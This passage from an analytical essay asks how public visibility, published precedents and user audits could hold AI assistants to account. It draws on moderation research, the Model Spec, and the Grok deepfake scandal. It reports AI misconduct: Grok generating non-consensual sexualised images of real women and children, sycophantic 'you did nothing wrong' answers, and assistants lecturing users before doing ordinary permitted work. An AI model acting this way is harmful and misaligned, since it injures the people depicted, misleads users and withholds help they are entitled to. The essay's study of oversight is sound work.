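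Even the increase in posting is somewhat doubtful. Some people who commented may have left before the explanation appeared, and other people may have read it without commenting. The comparison group is also a problem. The researchers identified onlookers by their activity on the forum in June, whereas people in the comparison group only had to have posted at some time in the previous six months and might already have lost interest. The onlookers could therefore have looked more active afterwards even if the explanations had no effect on them.

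Some evidence from Twitch, a live-streaming site, suggests that punishing one person restrains others. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Seering, Kraut and Dabbish of the effects of banning people for posting spam. Other users' spam still increased after a ban, but much less than in comparable periods without one.

If these results are typical, a community that made enforcement private would lose some participation and a little deterrence, which is less than one might expect from the theory. But none of these studies measured whether onlookers noticed or challenged bad decisions, and losing that scrutiny matters most for AI norms.

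### Removals nobody notices, and readers who leave it to others

Moderation in public communities is often less visible than these studies might suggest. Jhaver and colleagues planned to include r/politics and r/technology, which have millions of members, but had to drop them because their moderators hadn't posted any explanations. On Reddit, people who are already in a discussion can still open a post after its removal, but it no longer appears on the forum's main page, so someone who arrives later has no reason to suspect it existed.

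Readers who do see a removal may still be unable to judge it. A visitor to r/changemyview can see that a moderator removed a comment and usually why, but can't read the comment to check the reason. In *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) discuss claims that platforms remove more of what marginalised users post, and similarly argue that bias is difficult to assess because the processes behind removals are largely invisible.

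Readers may also leave a problem to others, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Latané and Darley argued in 1970 that each witness to an emergency feels less responsible when there are more witnesses. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, think this effect probably discourages people from stepping in on large forums. They tested whether it helps when somebody steps in, but didn't directly test whether the effect discourages people from doing so.

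Between November 2019 and April 2020, researchers used software to identify 26,298 Reddit users who had insulted someone and randomly assign 2,955 of them to receive a reply from an account that looked like an ordinary user's. Some replies asked for civility, some offered sympathy and some were just a joke image. People who got a reply were as likely as the others to insult someone in the following week. On average, people who got no reply posted 1.14 insults that week, while the groups that got replies posted between 1.17 and 1.28. Among people with a long record of insults, those who got a reply posted somewhat fewer than expected from their record. According to the paper's abstract, automated replies can effectively reduce insults, but the results support this only for the habitual offenders, and perhaps for some kinds of reply.

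A single reply from a stranger has little effect, so regulars who object together might achieve more. But once somebody objects, others may feel they no longer have to. In *Echoes of Norms* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, people who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet online read hateful posts and a chatbot's replies to them. A good reply could substitute for speaking up, while a poor one put some people off joining in and made others want to step in themselves. The researchers measured what people said they felt inclined to do, not what they did in a real dispute.

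These findings weaken the simple contrast between a public thread full of watchful readers and a lone AI user. None of these researchers measured how many readers of a real thread would report a moderator's mistake, so the 1% in the earlier example of a 200-reader thread remains a guess.

### Whether users obey and whether the system does

The Reddit studies measure how users behave, so they don't answer the question about AI, which is how the system behaves. The closest equivalent to that question would be a study of whether moderators apply their own rules more faithfully when people can watch them.

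The studies of Reddit's rules can't show whether moderation is fair, because they treat the moderators' decisions as correct. Matias counted a comment as breaking the rules if a moderator removed it, as did Srinivasan and colleagues, who state that they assume moderators don't remove acceptable comments. If a forum's moderators unfairly but predictably removed every comment that criticised them, users would soon learn to stop criticising them, and compliance would improve on this measure.

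Deterrence doesn't transfer easily to AI assistants either. A person who sees a moderator punish someone else may hesitate to post, but an assistant in one conversation isn't exposed to criticism of its answer in another. Its behaviour changes when the company retrains it or gives it new instructions, so public criticism would have to influence the company's staff.

The findings that apply to private AI conversations are mostly about users. The experiment on r/science suggests that people act differently if they see the rules when they need them. If AI users could see the relevant rule next to a refusal, they might be better able to tell whether the refusal was consistent with it. This is an extrapolation, since the newcomers in the experiment were applying the rules to their own comments, and judging a company's product is harder. An assistant that misstated its own rules would also mislead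 users, and nobody else would be in the conversation to correct it.

### Group chats the company can't read

Platforms also have hidden spaces. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption stops the company from reading messages in group chats, so moderation falls to each group's admins, who are often the people who created the group.

In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 admins in India to draft rules for their groups with Meta's AI assistant. Earlier research they review found that admins of work and study groups tend to enforce rules. Admins of family groups and open public groups mostly don't, either because correcting a senior relative would be awkward or because there are too many messages. Admins also tend to write a rule only after something has gone wrong.

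In the new study, admins of university and neighbourhood groups liked the assistant because it suggested rules they had overlooked. Admins of small groups of friends or relatives saw little use for it, and some thought that written rules might damage relationships. Many admins wanted other members to have a say in the rules. The sample was small, and all participants were between 20 and 40 and had some college education, so other admins may feel differently.

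In a WhatsApp group, the company can't see the messages, but members can see one another's messages and any warning the admin gives in the group. Almost the reverse is true of an AI chat. If an admin scolds one person for something that another did yesterday, the others can see the inconsistency and object or start a new group. So people can watch how someone enforces a norm even in a private space, as long as several of them are in it. They may still say nothing, as in the family groups where nobody wants to correct an elder.

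### What an advertisement archive does

Users can't see the targeted ads that other people are shown, much as they can't see other people's AI chats. Platforms can partly remedy this by publishing a copy of each ad in a searchable public archive, along with the advertiser's name and the dates it ran.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of all their ads. For each ad, they must state who paid, whether the advertiser targeted particular groups and by what main criteria, and how many people the ad reached. Each entry must stay available for a year after the ad last appeared. Milano and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser, who would probably never receive an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme. She could now search the archive for one. It wouldn't identify the individuals who had seen the ad, but she wouldn't need that information.

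Early archives of political ads had serious gaps. In *Platform ad archives: promises and pitfalls* (2019), Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues criticised how Facebook, Google and Twitter decided which ads were political, how weakly they checked who the buyers were, and how little they revealed about targeting. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues later found, in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), that Facebook missed more undeclared political ads than it caught, so the missed ads were also absent from its political archive. The EU's rule covers every ad, so no one has to decide which ones are political, but a list of the main targeting criteria still gives only a rough idea of who saw an ad.

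An archive of this kind would be much harder to build for AI conversations. Ads are written for the public, but a conversation with an assistant may include private details about the user's health, marriage or employer's plans. Removing the user's name might not be enough, since the details of a quarrel can identify the people in it. Publishing only the assistant's side would protect the user better, but readers often couldn't judge the answers. For example, they couldn't tell whether "You did nothing wrong" was flattery or good advice without knowing what the user had said.

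Ads are also shown repeatedly, so a critic who finds one bad entry in an ad archive may have found something a hundred thousand people saw. Most AI conversations happen only once, so a critic who found a bad answer in an archive of a million conversations wouldn't know whether anyone else had received a similar one. As with complaints, she would need a great many conversations, sorted by what went wrong in them, to see a pattern.

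The closest equivalent to an ad here is information that is the same for all of a company's users, such as its standing instructions to the model or the date of an update. A company could archive this information without exposing anyone's conversations. People could then see the company's instructions to the assistant, but not the assistant's replies.

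## Published decisions on platforms and published rules for AI

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. Platforms publish rules too, but some also publish decisions, so people can compare the rules with how they were applied.

### How a decision becomes a precedent

When Wikipedia's editors disagree, they argue on public pages that are archived. In 2017 they discussed whether articles should cite the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, and concluded that it was generally unreliable. A list of frequently disputed sources links to the discussion. An editor who removes a newcomer's citation of the paper can point to that discussion, and the newcomer can read both sides, argue that this citation is different, or start a new discussion. These precedents are fairly weak, since Wikipedia's policy is that consensus can change, but newcomers can find them as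 easily as veterans can.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions about posts, works more like a court. Its charter makes earlier decisions "highly persuasive" in later cases with substantially similar facts. The charter also requires Meta to consider whether it can feasibly apply a ruling to identical content it finds in a parallel context, even if nobody appealed those posts. Meta judges what is identical and what is feasible, so outsiders still have to watch how it makes those judgments.

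One of the Board's first cases began in October 2020, when an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed bare nipples. Software removed the post for nudity, although the company's rules made an exception for breast cancer awareness. The user appealed. After the Board chose the case, the company restored the post, admitted its mistake and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still heard the case, and in January 2021 it published a decision against the company with the facts, the rules and its reasons. Two years later it cited the case when it ruled on bare-chested photographs that a transgender and non-binary couple had posted in the United States.

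If the Board had accepted the company's argument, the user would still have got the post back, but no one would have had a decision to cite. Complaints to an AI assistant often end that way, with an apology and a better answer that only the user sees.

The EU has a much larger collection of decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. Each statement gives the type of restriction, the law or rule behind it and whether software made the decision, but it doesn't include the post. Researchers can count how often a platform applies a rule, but they can't check whether it treated two similar posts alike. The Board describes each post in detail but decides only a few dozen cases a year.

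### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and has published versions of it since 2024. It put the text in the public domain in a February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Old versions stay online, so anyone can compare the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) with the one from that April, which helps in a dispute about an old answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October version added a section that discourages the assistant from fostering emotional reliance on itself. A user complaining about an answer from the previous summer could check that this section didn't exist yet.

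Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects companies' announcements, dates the latest revision to 29 October 2026. The revision arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adds guidance on memory and personalisation and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. Users who disagree about an answer's style therefore have less guidance to cite, so past decisions would probably help them more than before.

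The Spec also contains worked examples, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as short prompts that usually come with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply provides the plan, and the unacceptable one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A user who gets a lecture after asking about opening a casino could reasonably cite this example. OpenAI says it keeps the number of examples small and doesn't mean them to simulate full, realistic conversations.

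OpenAI wants people to be able to "point to text when behavior surprises them". But the text, its Model Spec, describes behaviour that OpenAI is working towards, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. If a user shows that an answer broke the Spec, the company can reply that training hasn't caught up, that training taught the model something by accident, or that the situation was too unusual for training to have covered. OpenAI says all of these happen. The Spec also covers only the model, so it leaves out memory and custom instructions, which are part of the wider product and may also affect the answer.

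Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its present long form in January 2026, relies more on explanation. In it, Anthropic lists a few things Claude must never do, but mostly gives reasons and asks Claude to use its judgement. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI says the Spec is mainly for people. The constitution discusses some invented situations, such as an airline telling its customer-service assistant not to talk about the weather. It also mentions more specific guidelines that it doesn't reproduce. Readers can compare it with the much shorter list of principles that Anthropic published in 2023.

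Neither document includes decisions about real users' conversations. Release notes are slightly closer to published decisions, since they sometimes report that a company changed its mind. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a model called o4-mini after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected more "content flags". The note doesn't include what the model had written or which rule it had broken, so a user with a similar complaint couldn't use it as a precedent.

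### Two users and one rule

Suppose Ana and Ben each tell ChatGPT, on the same day, about a quarrel with a friend whose wedding they missed because of work. The assistant tells Ana that she did nothing wrong and Ben that he owes his friend an apology. Both look up the Model Spec and find that the assistant should avoid flattery.

Ana could conclude that the assistant was being honest, because people sometimes have to work. Ben could conclude the same, because people owe their friends apologies. Each answer is a plausible application of the rule. Someone would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two answers, and neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to look for the other's answer. A more detailed rule would help only if it were specific enough to show that one of the answers was wrong.

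On a forum, Ben could have cited Ana's thread, and the moderators might have had a good answer. Perhaps Ana had warned her friend a month ahead and Ben had simply not turned up.

Ana's and Ben's answers might also differ if Ana pays for ChatGPT Plus and Ben doesn't. Releasebot reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people who use ChatGPT free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. The main GPT-6 model stayed the same on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. From the public release note, Ana and Ben could learn only that their plans had different models. They would still need both answers to see what difference that made.

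### Proposals to build cases for AI

Researchers at the University of Washington began working on this gap with *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed a collection of questions people might ask an AI system, with judgements about which kinds of answer are appropriate.

The researchers began with legal advice and gathered 33 questions, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, with slight edits for clarity and anonymity. In one, a person running a mobile game company that sold its users' data asked for a legal strategy. In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, most of them practising lawyers. The experts considered five kinds of reply, from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and discussed what would make each suitable. For the game company, the experts wanted to know whether any users were minors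 and where the company operated.

The researchers then had GPT-4 write new versions of each question that varied one of these details at a time. In one version the company's advertisers collected no data, and in another they collected data and shared it with the company. Finally, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of reply was, and correct any invented details that made no sense. The paper gives no results from this last step, and the researchers didn't test whether the resulting collection changed any model's behaviour.

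In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether people and language models decide more accurately when working from past cases than from written rules. They first reported the test in 2023. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit forums to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 crowd workers from two demographic groups to rate how toxic posts were.

For each new item, software found the 15 most similar past cases. Participants marked the ones they considered true precedents, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision. Decisions counted as accurate if they matched what the forum or group had decided. In four of the five groups, people were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate with cases than with rules, and language models that followed a similar procedure were 21 to 33 points more accurate.

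The fifth group was r/AmITheAsshole, where cases made no significant difference to people or to models. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the forum tolerates ambiguous posts, but they didn't have enough data to check.

Cases had an advantage in this test because participants who used them saw samples of the decisions they were trying to match, while participants who used rules saw only the rules. The results therefore show that precedents can make new decisions more consistent with old ones, but not that the old ones were right. The study tested moderation and toxicity ratings, so it's unclear whether a chatbot's replies would improve in the same way.

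Participants also read the past cases and then gave their own verdicts, without having to follow the cases. In the four groups where cases had helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules, though on r/AmITheAsshole they were 20 points more accurate. So showing old decisions to its staff or its model might not be enough to make an AI company's answers more consistent, and the company might need a procedure that requires them to apply those decisions. Published cases could still help users, who need something to cite when they object.

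Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, wants to combine principles with cases. He worries that a model will interpret a word like "fair" from its training data in ways that are hard to predict. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic gathered principles from about a thousand people and reduced them to 75. Two groups of participants disagreed strongly about some principles, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and the majority view prevailed. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the Washington researchers.

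Under Caputo's proposal, people would choose principles and then judge sample cases that a model had written to illustrate them. If people with different principles chose the same outcome, the case would become a fixed point for later decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorised agreement when people agree on an outcome for different reasons. For instance, two people might agree that an assistant should tell Ben to apologise, one because she values honesty and the other because she values friendship.

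A common criticism of reasoning from cases is that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so people need a theory of which similarities matter. Sunstein concedes that some theory is necessary but thinks firm judgements about particular cases should usually take priority over general principles. The Washington researchers asked experts which details mattered, whereas Caputo would prefer people to judge many variations of a case until the important differences emerge. Experts may notice a legal risk that the public would miss, but they also end up deciding in advance which complaints of unequal treatment are worth considering.

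Caputo's essay contains no experiment, and he says experiments are needed to find out which of his suggestions would work. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet used the case-based approach to train a language model.

OpenAI funded *Case Repositories* through a grant programme and by 2026 was using the same legal analogy. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs "explicit rulings" to resolve messy ones. It says the Spec should serve as a statement of principles, a public framework and a process for making changes. OpenAI has changed the Spec many times in response to public feedback, so people can influence the rules. But no AI company appears to have extended the analogy to publishing decisions about its users' conversations.

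### Does a single model need precedent?

Courts need precedent partly because they have many judges, who would otherwise decide similar cases differently. A sceptic could say that a single AI model, which answers everybody with the same set of dispositions, should decide similar cases the same way without looking anything up.

This is a reasonable point about a single version of a model, but chance still affects its answers. Suppose a model tells people who missed a wedding that they did nothing wrong 30% of the time and tells them to apologise the other 70%. Two people who describe identical circumstances will get opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. One of them gets the worse answer even though the model's disposition is stable. The other 58% of the time, both get the same answer, and if they compared answers they might wrongly conclude that the model was consistent.

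Companies also replace their models often. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A user who returned the next day to ask why the assistant had refused her request in February would have got an explanation from a different model that could read the old refusal in the conversation.

Some changes are accidental. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time on two settings and unintentionally shortened it on a third. Users of the third setting got less thinking time than OpenAI intended until the company restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. They had no public notice of the mistake before then.

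Another problem with relying on a model's dispositions is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it flattered everyone equally, users would still want somebody to decide that its answers were wrong. The Board's decision in the breast cancer case was useful because the Board explained what the rule required, which nobody could have learned from watching the software remove more posts.

Outsiders could also use a published decision to test later models. If a company had publicly decided that the assistant should have told Ana to apologise, they could put her question to every later version and check whether it advised an apology.

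### Can invented cases do the work of real ones?

OpenAI already does something similar with invented cases. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a public set of 596 test prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as following the Spec.

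GPT-4o followed the Spec on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, failing about 77 prompts. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each situation is or how often it comes up. They also say part of the improvement is expected, because the test holds older models to newer rules. The scoring model rates each answer five times and the test uses the median rating. But the method as they describe it uses only one answer to each prompt, so it wouldn't show whether a model follows a rule for one user and breaks it for the next.

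Invented cases expose nobody's private life, and, like an outside tester's questions, they can differ in a single detail. Law schools use fictional cases in exercises for much the same reason. An invented case can also settle what a rule means before a bad answer harms anyone. If the Model Spec included a case about a missed wedding, Ana and Ben would each know roughly what the assistant should have said.

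But an invented case can't show that the assistant treated Ana and Ben differently, because it doesn't record anything that happened. It also covers only what its writers thought of. Guo and Wolfe mostly use simple, everyday requests in short conversations, and they plan to add longer and more adversarial ones. OpenAI says that real use includes many unusual situations that only show up at scale.

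The AI company also chooses which cases to invent. It can leave out a question that would embarrass it, and it never has to admit that it got a case wrong. The platform company that removed the breast cancer post would have preferred to correct its mistake and move on. People can cite that case today because someone else had the power to publish it.

The questions from r/legaladvice are a partial compromise, since real people wrote them and had already made them public. They probably include complications that a company wouldn't have thought to invent. They show what people need help with, but they don't come with an assistant's answers, so they can't show how a company's product treated those people. To show that, a company would have to publish decisions about real conversations, with the users' consent, and let someone else choose at least some of the cases.

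## The same AI in public replies and in a private app

Most AI assistants answer only in private, so nobody can check whether their companies would correct them differently if the answers were public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closest to allowing that comparison. On X, a social media platform with the same owner, anyone can tag Grok under a post and get an answer that other users can read. People can also use Grok privately through its own app and website. In the winter of 2025–26, people used both versions to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

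### From the outcry to the restrictions

Users began sending Grok's account large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs in late December. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

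Some of the women complained on X, and governments reacted within days. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to respond, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

X restricted the public account in two steps. On 8 January (some reports say the 9th), it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, as Holyrood reported, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

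AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tracked how the account's public images changed. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed 20,000 images that the account generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced the wider ban only on the 14th, so it had probably tightened Grok's filters before the announcement. The paid-only limit would have cut the number of images, but it would have lowered the share only if paying users requested different kinds of images from other users.

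The restrictions on X did not extend to the app and website. AI Forensics found that people could still use these to make far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity. Futurism (2026) noted that the web version did this for free while X charged for milder images.

For a June 2026 follow-up, WIRED reporters reviewed hundreds of public links to results from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. But researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced "undress" content, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. So xAI may have partly corrected the private product too, but later or less thoroughly.

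### Counting posts and collecting links

Researchers could measure the public channel because Grok's images on X were ordinary posts. Bouchaud collected them without filtering for content, classified them with Google's Gemini model and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues took their total from an analytics company that collects posts on X, and used two AI models to sort 525,000 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000.

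These three groups put the share of sexualised or scantily clad images at 53%, 41% and 65% respectively. They used different definitions and slightly different dates, and the 41% covers only images of women. Someone who distrusted one figure could compare it with the others or collect the posts again.

Knowing the total also allowed the CCDH to extrapolate from its sample. It found 101 sexualised images of children and estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, so the estimate is good enough to establish the scale of the problem. The group could also revisit the posts, and it found that 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible on 15 January, about two weeks into the scandal.

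Nobody outside xAI has a comparable list of what the app and website produce. Some results have public links, which WIRED relied on in June. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and Euronews (2026) reported that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Users had presumably made these conversations public, since outsiders can't open the others. People may be especially likely to share links to sexual images, or researchers to find them, so the sample could have come from an app where 1% of the output was sexual or from one where 60% was.

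Researchers can also open their own accounts. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Grok's app, website and X account using accounts posing as teenagers. Such tests can show what each version of Grok will produce on request, but not how often people request it.

A basic comparison of the two channels needs the share of abusive images in each, before and after the outcry. Researchers had both figures for X. They knew that the app and website could still produce explicit images in late January, but not how common these were then or in December. The evidence therefore supports the claim that X's public replies changed a great deal and that the private product still had the problem afterwards, but it can't show how much less the private product changed.

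### What else differed between the two

Even with all four numbers, we couldn't attribute a gap to visibility alone, because the two products had different rules. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X's January statement banned revealing edits of real people through Grok's X account everywhere, but promised to block such images in Grok more generally only where they were illegal. Musk also said that Grok was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. xAI's rules therefore allowed some of the explicit material in the app, but that defence doesn't cover sexual images of real people who hadn't consented.

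It also mattered that the people in the pictures could complain. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person who tagged Grok wasn't the author of the original post. If a stranger had Grok alter a woman's photograph in a reply to her own post, she had a good chance of seeing the result. If he had done it in the app, she might never have found out. That difference is, in one sense, the effect of visibility, but few bad answers from an AI have such an obvious victim. If Grok publicly told someone that he was right to miss a friend's wedding, the friend might not see the reply, and other readers might agree with it.

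Images are also much easier to judge than conversations. A reader can recognise a sexualised picture at a glance, and software can sort half a million pictures in a few days. Bad advice about a contract is harder to spot. Public pressure might therefore get an image generator fixed quickly while poor legal advice goes unnoticed for years.

Publicity also caused some of the harm, because an altered photograph does more damage when the subject's friends and colleagues can see it. X therefore had more to put right than a private app with the same images would have had. UK law reflected this to some extent. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already an offence, but creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February. Publicity probably spread the abuse as well, because each user who saw Grok comply learned that the request would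 work.

### Regulators could reach the public channel first

Regulators' powers also differed between public and private use. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (3 February 2026) explains that the Act mostly doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. It does cover them if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, or if they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok.

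The EU's case also began with the platform, when the European Commission announced on 26 January that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had already produced mentioned Grok as a risk. Grok had been replying in public for months by then, so its visibility and the duty to report risks had not been enough to get X to assess it.

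Neither case had produced a finding when X changed Grok, or for a long time afterwards. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed its investigation to illegal content by 14 October and had issued no provisional decision. Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as open in early December. Public anger and the threat of penalties seem to have led X to act before any ruling, although nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

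The scandal also led to new rules for private use. An EU ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in early December 2026. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes it as a response to the outrage over Grok. The ban targets the tools, so it should apply even when nobody posts the result. The UK government also sought powers to bring chatbots clearly within the Online Safety Act, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. If these measures work, a norm that came out of a public dispute will apply to private use of Grok. The same could happen with other faults, provided they also appear in public.

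### Public replies that hardly anyone reads

Unusually many people watched the image episode. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied the account's more ordinary work, mostly answering questions and checking claims. They searched X's data service minute by minute for Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, when Grok joined public threads, to 28 May 2025, and retrieved the post that had prompted each reply. After dropping pairs with a missing post and replies written by other automated accounts, they had 169,137 prompts with their answers.

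People posted 79.8% of the prompts as replies in existing threads, typically hours after the thread had started. The median Grok reply appeared on a screen 44 times and got no likes, replies or reposts. At least half of the replies therefore drew no public response, including objections.

In the earlier invented example, a thread with 200 readers had an 87% chance of producing at least one report of a breach. With 44 readers, the chance is about 36%. Even that is too high, because some of the 44 impressions were probably the same person looking twice, and readers often leave it to someone else to object. The chance is still far higher than the 1% for a private conversation with one user.

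The sample comes from Grok's first three months in public threads, when many people were trying it out, and 76.8% of the sampled users prompted it only once. The sample also excludes deleted posts, which may have included some of the most disputed exchanges. A median is a poor guide to the few replies that reach large audiences, and a fault that is common enough will eventually appear in one of them.

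People probably had reason to object to many of Grok's public replies. Bobek and colleagues cite research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time. X allows public correction through Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and X displays those that raters with differing views find helpful. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received a note, and raters found just 18.8% of those notes helpful. Posts that attracted more Grok prompts were no more likely to get a helpful note. The researchers looked at notes on the posts people asked about, so they didn't measure how often anyone corrected Grok's own answers.

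Readers may also react differently to an AI's answer than to a person's. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 replies in which people corrected a false claim themselves with 50 in which they used Grok to do it. Within 24 hours, 36 of the people who wrote their own corrections had received a personal attack, and none of those who used Grok had. The sample is small and includes only corrections that got a reply. Some of the Grok group had merely asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than correcting someone. Caramancion counted personal attacks, not disagreement, so readers may have disputed Grok's answers politely or not at all. If people find it safer to bring in Grok, they might use it to raise objections they would otherwise keep to themselves, or they might stop arguing once Grok has answered.

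A public reply with 44 impressions can still be useful later, because researchers can collect it along with thousands of others. Bouchaud and the CCDH could study images whether or not anyone had noticed them at the time, as long as the posts were available and could be collected in bulk. Musk, X's owner, has tried to make such collection harder. In 2023 he sued the CCDH, claiming that it had broken the law by collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the group counted Grok's images.

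## How users have compared their private experiences

Researchers could collect Grok's public replies in bulk, but nobody outside an AI company can do that with private conversations. Users can still tell one another what an assistant said. Several times, enough of them have done so to show that an assistant had changed, and the company later published an account of what had gone wrong. Outsiders can use these accounts to check how quickly users noticed a fault and how much their complaints mattered.

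### Cropped photos and hotel scores

People compared their experiences of algorithms well before they had chatbots. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour during ordinary use of a system and then investigated it. The paper divides this process into four phases: someone notices a problem, usually by accident; they tell other people; some of those people propose explanations and test them; and, if the audit gets far enough, the company changes the system, or the press or a court takes up the complaint.

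One audit began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview so that only the lighter-skinned person appeared. The user flipped the picture and got the same result. Others tested their own pictures, including one with Senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. After press coverage, Twitter promised to rely less on the software and give users more control over cropping.

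These users had an advantage over AI users because every test was a public post. Anyone who doubted a result could post the same picture and look at the preview. An AI user can copy a friend's question into her own assistant, but she may get a different answer by chance or because of personalisation.

Shen and colleagues also compare complaints about two review sites. From about 2011, small business owners suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They discussed the problem on Yelp's own forums, tested their theories and brought almost 700 lawsuits, none of which succeeded. On Booking.com, guests found that giving a hotel the lowest mark for everything produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum, so they warned people in their hotel reviews. Few people heard about the problem, but Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score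 to 1, probably in part because of these complaints.

The Booking.com guests were nearly as isolated as AI users, yet they did better than the business owners because each guest could prove the fault alone, by entering the lowest marks and looking at the total. The business owners had to show a pattern across many businesses, and a forum wasn't enough for that.

Shen and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of audit. In an *instance-based* audit, one example is enough to show a problem, as when Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas. In a *comparison-based* audit, people have to compare several results to show that anything is wrong. Most complaints about flattery require comparison, because "You did nothing wrong" may be a good answer until someone finds that the assistant tells everybody the same thing.

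The researchers searched news and social media for cases, so they could only find audits that had attracted some attention. Their cases show how such audits can work, but not how many people noticed something odd and told nobody.

### A tool for comparing

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *WeAudit*, a website to help people audit AI systems in this way. Users can put the results of two prompts side by side, write a structured report about what seems harmful, and discuss it on a forum. The researchers tried it with 45 students at an American university, who looked for harmful biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

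Of the 164 reports the students submitted, 74% compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the pictures for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The study had no group working without the tool, so it is unclear how many of these problems the students would have found anyway.

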